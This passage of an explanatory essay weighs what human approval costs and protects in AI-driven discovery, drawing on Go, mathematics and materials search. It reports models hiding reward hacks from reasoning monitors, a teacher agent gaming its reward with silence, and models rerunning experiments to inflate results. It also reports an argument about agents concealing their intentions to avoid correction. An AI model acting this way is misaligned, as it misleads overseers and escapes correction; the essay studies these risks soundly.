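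The theorem matters because the reward is imperfect. Cohen and colleagues assume that a policy with nearly maximal reward is likely to be bad, for example because the system has seized control of its own reward. More data on human behaviour hardly helps. It affects the bound only because new events become more complicated as the simple ones happen, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect is extremely slow. An open-ended search makes the problem worse because it is meant to produce new events.

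To test whether real systems behave this way, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and served as the imitator. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers capped the agent's divergence from the imitator over a whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms.

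The agents learned to say nothing, because the student tended to stay silent when the teacher did, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. An agent used much of its allowed divergence from the imitator early in the conversation to establish the silence, then needed little to maintain it. A divergence of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the untrained model's conversations were preferred 85% of the time over those of agents allowed 10 nats, and 89% of the time over those of agents allowed 20.

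The experiment had only three successful runs at each limit, and the behaviour it produced, a silent teacher, is not catastrophic. It supports the claim that a system can use a small allowance to switch permanently to simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but it does not confirm the theory's more alarming claim that the highest-scoring policies are themselves simple. The theorem also concerns an imitator that no real computer could run.

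The amount of harm depends on how the reward goes wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that if very large errors in the reward are rare enough, a system under a KL penalty can still achieve excellent results by the designers' real standard. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are not rare enough, some policies earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested did not appear to have heavy-tailed errors. A materials search might, since a simulator could occasionally give an extremely high score to an impossible structure.

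Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis about human behaviour that is still plausible. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the technician's true behaviour is among the plausible hypotheses, the limit is at least as strict as one based on the technician herself. Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better-scoring options in a base distribution, would also benefit from a base distribution built this way.

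Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. An earlier theorem shows that its requests for help eventually become rare, but in a materials search it would probably make most of them just when it reached something new. Cohen and colleagues also concede that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

### Clean reasoning, unchanged behaviour

Judges often approve a description of an option, such as a written plan or the reasoning behind it. Training can then improve the description without improving what the system does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which this seems to have happened by accident. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

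Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, features of the model's solutions that suggested reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who judged the run by that reasoning would have thought it was going well. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

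This was one small run, and no production model came out of it. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was not exposed to the penalty, the talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. That makes the penalty the likely cause of the concealment, unlike in MONA's loan experiment. Even at the end of the run with the exposed reasoning, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so reading its reasoning would have caught most of them.

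Light training pressure on a model's reasoning may even help. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, reports that a language model reading another model's reasoning caught reward hacking far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. It also reports that including such a monitor in the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents, as long as training did not optimise hard against it. It is hard for a developer to know when the pressure has become too strong, because concealed hacking and real improvement look the same to the monitor.

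A limit on divergence can have a similar effect even when nobody scores the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to cheat on their training tasks. With a KL penalty, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A plausible explanation is that the penalty kept the reasoning close to the original model's, which describes honest attempts, while the reward changed the answers.

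The chemist should therefore be wary of approving the materials system's experiments based on its explanations if training has rewarded it for explanations she likes. She can still use its reasoning as evidence if developers score the experiments and leave the reasoning out of the reward. Google gave the accidental run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

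### Approved steps, unapproved whole

A chemist might approve a bleach rinse for some glassware and, on another day, an acid rinse. Each is routine, but together they can release chlorine gas. This can happen even if the chemist judged each rinse correctly and nobody deceived anyone.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. If a forbidden capability requires two others at once, and two agents each have a different one, neither agent can reach it alone but the pair can. A developer who validates components one at a time therefore has no guarantee that the system they form is safe.

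Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for safety failures that arise when updates combine in agents that update themselves. The language model stayed fixed, but the software around it kept revising the agent's memory, instructions and tools. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group allowed to use the bank accounts on file, and another adds a new account to that file. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

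For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent with neither, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was unsafe with both updates but safe in the other three runs. On a test of banking tasks, 22 of 157 eligible pairs failed. On two broader tests, 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243 failed. They also found 18 failures that occurred only with three updates together, when every single update and every pair was safe. Nobody had designed the updates to cause trouble, so MONA's main protection, which removes the incentive to assemble a harmful plan, would not help much here.

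With three kinds of component, the number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of versions of each, so checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. The team instead built a monitor that keeps a map of likely interactions and checks only those involved in the agent's next action. It had to check between 20% and 34% of actions, and it reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% on all three tests. The failures are therefore quite manageable if combinations are checked as well as individual components.

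Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can always predict whether a language model with access to a general-purpose computer will run something equivalent to a given dangerous program. Strict limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle, but still far too hard to compute in general. These results concern the worst case, and a developer can still refuse every plan that a checker cannot verify. However, that policy would also refuse many safe plans, which raises the discovery cost.

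### How much of the safety case survives

Approval can reduce risk even if some approved options are unsafe. Suppose that 5% of the materials system's proposals are unsafe, and that the chemist approves 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. The unsafe share of the experiments that go ahead is then

$$\frac{0.05\times0.10}{0.05\times0.10+0.95\times0.90}\approx 0.6\%.$$

If the system learns to present unsafe proposals so well that the reviewer approves half of them, the unsafe share of approved proposals rises to 2.8%. If she approves 90% of them, the share returns to 5%, and her approval reassures people without reducing the risk. The share could rise further if the system starts making more unsafe proposals because they are approved so easily. Whether even 0.6% is acceptable depends on the harm, since a laboratory can tolerate many more ruined samples than explosions.

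Narrowing therefore helps when judges can evaluate what they approve, but otherwise it can mislead them. The chemists who approved the dye experiment could judge it well because they reviewed the complete design. A judge who sees only a persuasive summary, or one step of a long plan, is much less able to do so.

Judges can approve individual steps or whole plans, and both have drawbacks. MONA relies on steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, but steps that are harmless individually can combine into a harmful plan. Judges who review the whole plan might notice this, but a long plan is harder to understand and gives the system more room to mislead them. Developers can combine both kinds of review and check the state of the laboratory as the work proceeds. They would be unwise to relax containment just because every step was approved.

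## Human judgement as a ceiling on discovery

Judges make a search more dangerous when they approve a harmful option, but they can also reject an option that would have worked. A system that learns from their scores will then stop proposing that option, even if the judges are honest, well informed and hard to fool.

Two leading researchers in reinforcement learning think that this limits what AI can discover. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter written for an MIT Press book, argue roughly as follows:

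1. Human raters score an action before anyone knows its consequences.
2. Some of the best strategies look poor to raters at that point.
3. An agent that gets its rewards from raters learns to do what they score highly.
4. So the agent will not discover the strategies that raters undervalue.

They write that relying on such scores usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance.

The first premise concerns when the score is given, so an outcome reward can still be a human opinion, as when someone eats a cake and reports that it was delicious. Silver and Sutton call outcome rewards "grounded" and want agents to learn mainly from them. For the materials system, they would replace the chemist's opinion of a proposed alloy with measurements of its strength.

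Silver and Sutton support the second premise with history. An agent trained to reason as people did 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained to reason as people did 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. An agent that learns only from human judgement has no such test, so Silver and Sutton expect it to become an echo chamber for what people already believe.

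### How high the ceiling is

Suppose the materials system can propose three alloys whose true strengths, on some scale, are 60, 80 and 100. The chemist would have thought of the first one herself. She scores them 60, 75 and 20, marking the third down because it breaks a rule of thumb she trusts. Training on her scores leads the system to the second alloy, which is stronger than any she would have thought of but a fifth weaker than the best.

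What raters can recognise therefore sets the ceiling, which may be well above what they can produce. This is why Lindner, one of MONA's developers, could be optimistic about an agent trained on his approval.

Adding raters corrects only some mistakes. If the chemist had misread the third proposal, her colleagues' scores would pull the average back up. But if the whole profession trusts the same rule of thumb, the average will be as wrong as she is. The bias towards typical answers that Zhang and colleagues measured looks like a shared mistake.

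The ceiling can also rise as raters learn. Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, changed how people play chess and Go. A Go expert today would presumably approve of some moves the same expert would have marked down in 2015. But a player had to make those moves before experts approved of them. The argument therefore applies most strongly to the first discovery of something, and much less to its later use.

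### Move 37

The usual evidence for the ceiling comes from Go, where Silver led DeepMind's work. AlphaGo used one neural network, trained on expert games, to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. The program then improved by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. In the second game it played Move 37. Google DeepMind's account of the project, *AlphaGo*, puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

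AlphaGo could choose such an unlikely move because of how its search worked. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the rule for a later version, and the original was almost identical. The program plays out many possible continuations in simulation, and each time it explores the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(a)}.$$

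Here *Q* is the search's average estimated result for the move so far, *P* is the probability the network assigns to the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *n* is the total number of tries, and *c* is a constant. In the version of AlphaGo that played Lee, *P* came from the network trained on human games.

Suppose a familiar move has a probability of one half and an odd one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the search has tried only the familiar move and rates the two equally, it will first try the odd move after about 5,000 tries of the familiar one. If the odd move then looks excellent, its *Q* is high and the search keeps returning to it. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* similarly argues that Move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability.

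A model of human play determined where AlphaGo looked first, and AlphaGo's estimates of who would win determined which move it played. Move 37 is therefore a poor example of a search that ignores human play. AlphaGo played better when its search used the network trained to imitate experts than when it used a stronger network trained by self-play. Its developers guessed that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

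A strict limit on divergence from human play would have made the move expensive. An agent that is certain to play a move to which the human model gives 1 in 10,000 uses up

$$\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2 \text{ nats}.$$

Cohen and colleagues allowed 10 nats for a whole conversation in their teacher experiment. With the same limit for a game of Go, an agent could make about one move like Move 37 and would have to play like a human the rest of the time.

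However, the 1 in 10,000 figure for Move 37 estimates how often people would play the move, and they might approve of moves they would never play. In the fourth game, Lee played Move 78, which Google DeepMind also puts at 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win. People can therefore choose options that a model of human behaviour rates as very improbable. Lee called AlphaGo creative after seeing Move 37, but no panel of professionals had scored the move before AlphaGo played it.

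### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned without human games. It started with random moves, played against itself, and received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier Go programs had ruled out moves that are nearly always bad, such as filling in one's own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero allowed every legal move. During training, a quarter of the starting probability assigned to moves in each position came from random noise, so that any move might be tried.

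After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of training without human data. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, the new design alone added roughly 1,200 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

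AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent because it used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. The table gives the ratings from DeepMind's internal tournament, in which AlphaGo Zero played with a larger network after 40 days of training.

| Program | Trained on human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
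| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero won a separate match against Master by 89 games to 11. Master had learned from human games, but it also used board features that its designers had chosen by hand, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games. Still, the result suggests that human knowledge had become a handicap.

Starting from human play was a small handicap by human standards. The Go program AlphaGo Master started this way and still beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. It could surpass human level because it went on to learn from wins and losses.

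Pure imitation did much worse. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design only to predict expert moves and the results of games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This is good evidence that imitating humans limits performance, but only indirect evidence that relying on human approval does, since no version of AlphaGo was rewarded for pleasing a judge.

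The Go results make the second premise very plausible. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later played previously unknown variations more often. It also learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost immediately, only much later in its training. A teacher who scored its progress by human standards might have thought the training was going badly.

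About ten hours into training, the corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often included a weak move. It could explore such moves because losing a game against itself had almost no consequences. A laboratory that tried millions of bad ideas would run out of money, and one of them might destroy the laboratory.

### A reward for readable reasoning

Language models allow a more direct measurement of what is lost by pleasing people, though on a narrower question. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason almost entirely from outcome rewards. The model earned reward for giving the right final answer to a mathematics problem or writing a program that passed the tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Nobody scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because of the risk of reward hacking.

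DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as an example of an agent finding its own way to solve problems. But R1-Zero started from a model trained on a huge amount of human writing, so it is closer to AlphaGo Master than to AlphaGo Zero.

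DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages. DeepSeek trained its next model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of readable examples first, then added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless scored higher than R1-Zero on the mathematics competition, at 79.8%. It scored slightly lower on a set of hard science questions, at 71.5% against 73.3%. The two models differed in several stages of training, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the language reward. But they show that a developer can add human examples and preferences to a system trained on outcomes without obviously limiting how well it can perform.

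Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for an AI's thinking. If they are right, requiring readable reasoning should hold systems back more as they find better alternatives. It held this model back only slightly, and readable reasoning helps anyone trying to catch reward hacking. But a reward for consistent language affects only how a model writes down an idea. The ceiling argument is about penalising ideas that look unpromising, which could limit discovery far more.

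### The Navier–Stokes proof

After games, mathematics is the field that best supports Silver and Sutton's argument, because a proof checker can supply the reward without anyone judging whether an approach looks sensible. They give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

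In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved a much harder problem. It proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether this could happen, and a million-dollar Millennium Prize was offered for the answer. OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

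OpenAI's claimed breakthrough is a doubtful candidate for mathematics' Move 37, because *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) traces its method, known as "forcing", to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Who brought the method to this problem is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge (of Anthropic) had used it on the related Euler equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about their progress. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company denies any ties to other research. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem independently and by completely different means, but the company's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

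The ceiling argument depends less on who is right about the credit than on whether mathematicians would have rejected the approach in advance. At least two mathematicians were already pursuing it, so a version of the system that needed mathematicians' approval for each approach might well have found the same proof. If OpenAI's account is right, the different route to the Euler result would be a better candidate for an idea that people had overlooked, but experts might still have approved that route even though it differs from Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

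Later work also makes it hard to separate the human ideas from the machine's. OpenAI's result allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force in November 2026. They chose the direction themselves, used AI to pursue it, and went further than OpenAI's model had.

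The proof shows that a search with an exact outcome reward can produce a first-rate result, but it is little evidence that requiring human approval would have prevented that result.

### Fields without an exact score

Most fields have no test as exact as the rules of Go or a proof checker. A drug that shrinks a tumour in a dish, for example, may still harm the patient. Scientific results can therefore be harder to judge than AlphaGo's Move 37, which *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes as a signal that AI was ready for real scientific problems.

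Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurable signals, such as heart rate, exam results, energy use and profit. They suggest a neural network could combine these signals into a reward that suits each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the reward in response. The system could then learn mostly from outcomes, guided by a small amount of human feedback.

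Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on reinforcement-learning agents, accepts much of the case for learning from experience but thinks this remedy is dangerous. A sufficiently capable agent rewarded for a user's heart rate and steps might earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise. Adding a penalty for signs of distress creates an incentive to suppress those signs. Letting the user choose among many such rewards does not help if every one of them produces terrible results when an agent pursues it hard enough.

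Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and correct the reward in time, much as managers change a target when they see employees gaming it. They acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. They also think the slowness of physical experiments may act as a brake, since even an AI-designed drug has to go through trials.

Byrnes agrees that correcting the reward works for current systems and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will stop working once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent would behave well while people could still change it. Slow drug trials do not help much, because the agent can hide its intentions while it waits.

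Byrnes's objection doesn't refute the argument that human judgement limits discovery. He considers MONA too limiting and thinks highly capable AI will probably need long-term goals. He also notes that Silver and Sutton welcome strategies that people don't understand, while their colleagues who developed MONA are trying to prevent them. He thinks both groups are describing the same ability. If he is right, removing the ceiling would also remove some protection, at least with current methods. He thinks a safe reward for such agents probably exists, but says nobody has found it.

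His examples involve agents with long-term goals and the power to act on people. A program that searches for proofs and can only submit them to a checker has far fewer ways to cause harm, so the objection applies only weakly to it. The materials system again falls between the two, especially if it controls real equipment.

Outcome rewards have a further drawback for dangerous experiments, because they arrive only after someone has tried the option. If an unfamiliar azide explodes, the system learns that the test was a bad idea, but people nearby may already be hurt. This is a reason to keep some human judgement before the experiment, though not necessarily the kind that Silver and Sutton criticise. The chemist can refuse a test because it looks hazardous without marking down every test that looks unpromising. She will still refuse some safe tests, but preventing injury is a better reason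 to exclude them than doubting that they will succeed.

### Removing approval does not supply ideas

Even if human approval limits what a system can discover, the system won't necessarily find something remarkable once people stop scoring its ideas. The research group Epoch AI tested something close to this in October 2026, in an experiment where two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a better way to train language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

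Each model had to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next, and measured performance determined whether it had succeeded. The comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen. In SDPO, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

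GPT-5.6 Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Epoch AI put Fable 5's figure at 2%, and Owen and Bye describe its method as failing to improve performance.

Both models also gamed the measurement. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their reasoning showed awareness that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing some reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Measurements of a training method vary from run to run, unlike a proof checker's results, so an outcome reward can mislead even when it is a plain number.

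Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to have memorised the SDPO paper but still fell short of its results. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after some disappointing experiments. This suggests the models were short of persistence and experimental skill as well as ideas.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on a later Epoch AI test of a wider range of work, in which none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

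Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that human judgement had already shaped all of these models, because developers had trained them on human writing and usually on human preferences as well. If that training had narrowed what the models tend to propose, removing human approval at the last stage would come too late. Epoch AI's test cannot settle this, because it included no model without such training and involved only one invention and very few attempts. It does rule out the simple idea that a capable model, a computing budget and a number to maximise are enough to produce a discovery.

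### Counting discoveries that nobody made

Nobody knows how many discoveries the ceiling prevents, because nobody has seen the missed results. The chemist can't even list all the missed proposals, because the system stopped making some of them once it learned that she would reject them.

Famous examples such as AlphaGo's Move 37 don't help much in estimating the value of looking in unlikely places, because people remember the strange moves that won, not the far larger number that would have lost. An estimate has to count those failures as well.

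Some missed discoveries are only delayed. If one laboratory rejects an alloy and another finds it two years later, the rejection has delayed the alloy by two years. That delay may matter little or do great harm, depending on what the alloy is for.

A narrowed search spends the same budget on approved options instead, so the cost of narrowing is a difference between averages,

$$\text{cost} = \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{wide}}] - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{narrow}}],$$

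where *V* is the total value of what each search finds. This can be negative even if the narrowed search misses a great deal.

Chance makes the difference hard to measure. Suppose that the materials system can run 1,000 tests. Approved options succeed 2% of the time, and each success is worth 1. Unapproved options succeed only once in 500 tests, but each success is worth 15. A search restricted to approved options earns 20 on average. A search that divides its tests equally earns

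$$500 \times 0.02 \times 1 + 500 \times 0.002 \times 15 = 25.$$

The wider search is better on average, but it has about a 37% chance (0.998^500) of finding none of the rare successes. In those runs its total is around 10, half that of the narrowed search. Someone who ran each search once could easily conclude that the narrowed search is better. A fair test needs more runs when the value of a wide search depends more heavily on a few rare finds.

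A fair test would also start both searches from the same system and give them the same budget, so that only the approval differed. The match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master came fairly close to such a test for human data. The budget should include time, because the correction for slow training removed more than half of Sol's apparent gain. Someone other than the system should check the results, and rerun the searches if the results vary by chance. The test should count the harm each search causes as well as its discoveries, or the wider search will look better than it is.

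Epoch AI's design is a practical starting point. It used a discovery that people had already made but that was hidden from the models, so the researchers knew what the models could miss. Someone could run the same task twice, once letting the models choose experiments freely and once requiring a panel of researchers to approve each idea. The panel would also need to not know the answer, which is difficult with a published result. Keeping the answer from the models is no easier, as the two newer models showed.

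This design would probably underestimate how much human approval limits discovery. Any discovery people have already made came from an idea that someone considered worth trying. The ceiling argument is mostly about ideas that nobody would have considered worth trying, and a test based on rediscovery can't include them.

A laboratory could learn a little more by running a random sample of the experiments its judges rejected as unpromising, leaving out any they thought dangerous. If 500 such tests produced no successes, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.6%, but in the example above a rate of 0.2% was enough to make the wider search better. The sample would also miss every idea the system had already learned not to propose, so the laboratory would have to draw some of its tests from a copy of the system that had never been trained on the judges' scores.

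## When human guidance helps a search discover more

In a very large space, a narrower search can find as much of value as a wider one, or more, because most new things are worthless and any budget covers only a tiny part of the space. The case against narrowing depends on the wider search finding more.

Suppose the materials system could make a million compounds, of which 100 are useful, but can run only 1,000 tests. If it picks compounds at random, it will find 0.1 useful ones on average. Now suppose the chemist screens the list first. She throws out 99% of the useless compounds but also, by mistake, half of the useful ones. About 10,050 compounds remain, 50 of them useful, so the system will find about five useful ones in 1,000 tests. Her screening makes the search fifty times as productive, even though the system can never find the useful compounds she threw out.

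In general, if a filter keeps a fraction *g* of the useful options and a fraction *f* of all options, it multiplies the yield of each test by

$$\frac{g}{f}, \qquad \text{here } \frac{0.5}{0.01005} \approx 50.$$

The screened search has found everything it can after about 10,000 tests. The random search catches up after about 500,000 and finds more with further testing. The ratio also counts all useful options as equally valuable, whereas in the earlier example each unapproved success was worth 15 approved ones.

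Some real search spaces are very barren. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about control of Europe, a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a position where only two actions would dislodge a crucial unit, and a random choice has about a one-in-a-million chance of being either. The paper's program, DORA, looked for new moves by making small changes to moves that already seemed good. In a two-player version of the game, this produced an agent rated 1,023, compared with 956 when the added moves were random and 927 when no moves were added. DORA used no human data, so the filter that a barren space needs doesn't have to come from humans.

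Human knowledge can still be a good filter. *Discovery under Hypothesis Redundancy* (2026) compares different starting points in a search for predictive factors. Starting points from a language model, which is trained on human writing, had a yield of 35%, against 15% for random ones. They also scored nearly twice as high on a measure of how far they departed from existing factors.

### How OMNI chooses what to learn

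The best-known attempt to build human judgement into an open-ended search is *OMNI*, short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness". Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) designed it to keep agents learning new skills without getting stuck on trivial ones. An agent in a kitchen, for instance, could endlessly learn slightly different ways to arrange the silverware.

OMNI first estimates which tasks the agent can currently learn. It tests the agent regularly and compares a recent average of its success rate on each task with a slower-moving average. A large difference means the agent is improving at the task or forgetting it, and should practise it. Tasks that the agent always fails or has already mastered show little change, so they get little practice.

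OMNI then gives a language model a list of the tasks that the agent does well and asks which others people would find interesting to learn next. The chance of practising a task is proportional to

$$\text{learning progress} \times m, \qquad m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if interesting} \\ 0.001 & \text{if boring.} \end{cases}$$

The agent trains on tasks drawn with these probabilities, and the cycle repeats. OMNI doesn't ban boring tasks, but the agent rarely practises them.

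Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone. They ran the comparison in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft; BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions; and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned at a 20% success rate in the first two environments and above 60% in the kitchen.

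| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter total includes boring tasks, so the agent learned more tasks overall despite rarely practising most of them. Skills presumably carried over, since an agent that can collect one piece of wood already knows much of what it needs to collect seven. With OMNI, the agent learned 14 of the 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, compared with 9 when it used learning progress alone.

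However, the researchers themselves had made interesting tasks rare in Crafter. They chose the 15 interesting tasks and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting more of the same item, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. OMNI did almost as well as a version that used a perfect judge of interest in place of the language model. This shows that the language model could recognise which tasks the researchers considered interesting, but the test contained no task that looked boring and turned out to be important.

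The kitchen's unlimited range of tasks makes it a more realistic test, but the comparison between methods is harder to interpret. For OMNI, GPT-4 proposed tasks that were meant to be interesting and learnable. The other two methods used randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard. Much of OMNI's lead could therefore come from choosing tasks of the right difficulty, which is useful guidance but has little to do with human taste.

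### Later models of interestingness

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed environment. A language model proposes a new task, then writes the code for a simulated world and a reward. Before training, a second check compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it seems uninteresting. The system records tasks that the agent tried and failed, because they help it propose more suitable ones. It does not use the discarded tasks this way, so nobody finds out whether any of them would have led to further discoveries.

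A filter of this kind has to work before the results are known. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) points out that most formal measures of interest calculate a learner's gain only after the work is done, whereas an open-ended search has to decide beforehand where to direct its effort. Silver and Sutton's outcome rewards don't remove the need to forecast that gain, but the forecast can come from the system's own experience of what worked instead of from human opinion.

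Asking for interesting results may not be the best way to get them. Agarwal and colleagues ran their AutoDiscovery system with different rewards and had people rate the findings. The average rating for interest was 0.74 when the system was rewarded for hypotheses a language model judged interesting, and 0.76 when it was rewarded for those the model judged surprising. The difference is small, but it doesn't support rewarding interest directly.

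Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it, so they suggest correcting the model with new human ratings as the search proceeds. This could fix the model's errors about what people find interesting, but not people's own errors about what will prove useful.

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) measured how well a statistical model could predict which theorems Mathlib contributors mark as the main results in each file. Mathlib is a large library of computer-checked proofs. The model used features of each theorem and its proof, such as the proof's length relative to the statement. Given one marked and one unmarked theorem from the same field, it ranked the marked one higher 78% of the time. Adding data on how often later proofs used the theorem did not improve the predictions.

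The proof was already available for those predictions, but a system deciding which conjecture to pursue doesn't have one. In a separate collection of ordinary mathematics papers, predictions based on features of the statement alone identified the results that authors highlighted only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model identified them 67% of the time.

Definitions were even harder to judge. Features available when someone wrote a definition identified the main ones 61% of the time, compared with 55% for a language model and 68% for later use. A search that reshapes a field would probably need to produce new concepts as well as new theorems, and new concepts are hard to judge in advance. Gangloff suggests that such a system could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

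All of these figures measure agreement with mathematicians, not the value of the mathematics, so rejecting a valuable theorem that every mathematician had ignored would count as correct.

### When success depends on other people

Some discoveries are useful only if they fit with what other people do. In Diplomacy, for example, one player can support another's attack only if their orders match exactly. Researchers used "no-press" versions of the game, which forbid conversation, so players must rely on shared habits.

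Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that lets a program plan ahead while staying fairly close to human play. The program first learns a model τ that imitates people. It then looks for a way of playing, π, that maximises

$$\text{expected score} - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

The weight λ sets how much it costs to depart from human play. With enough planning, the probability of a move *a* approaches

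$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

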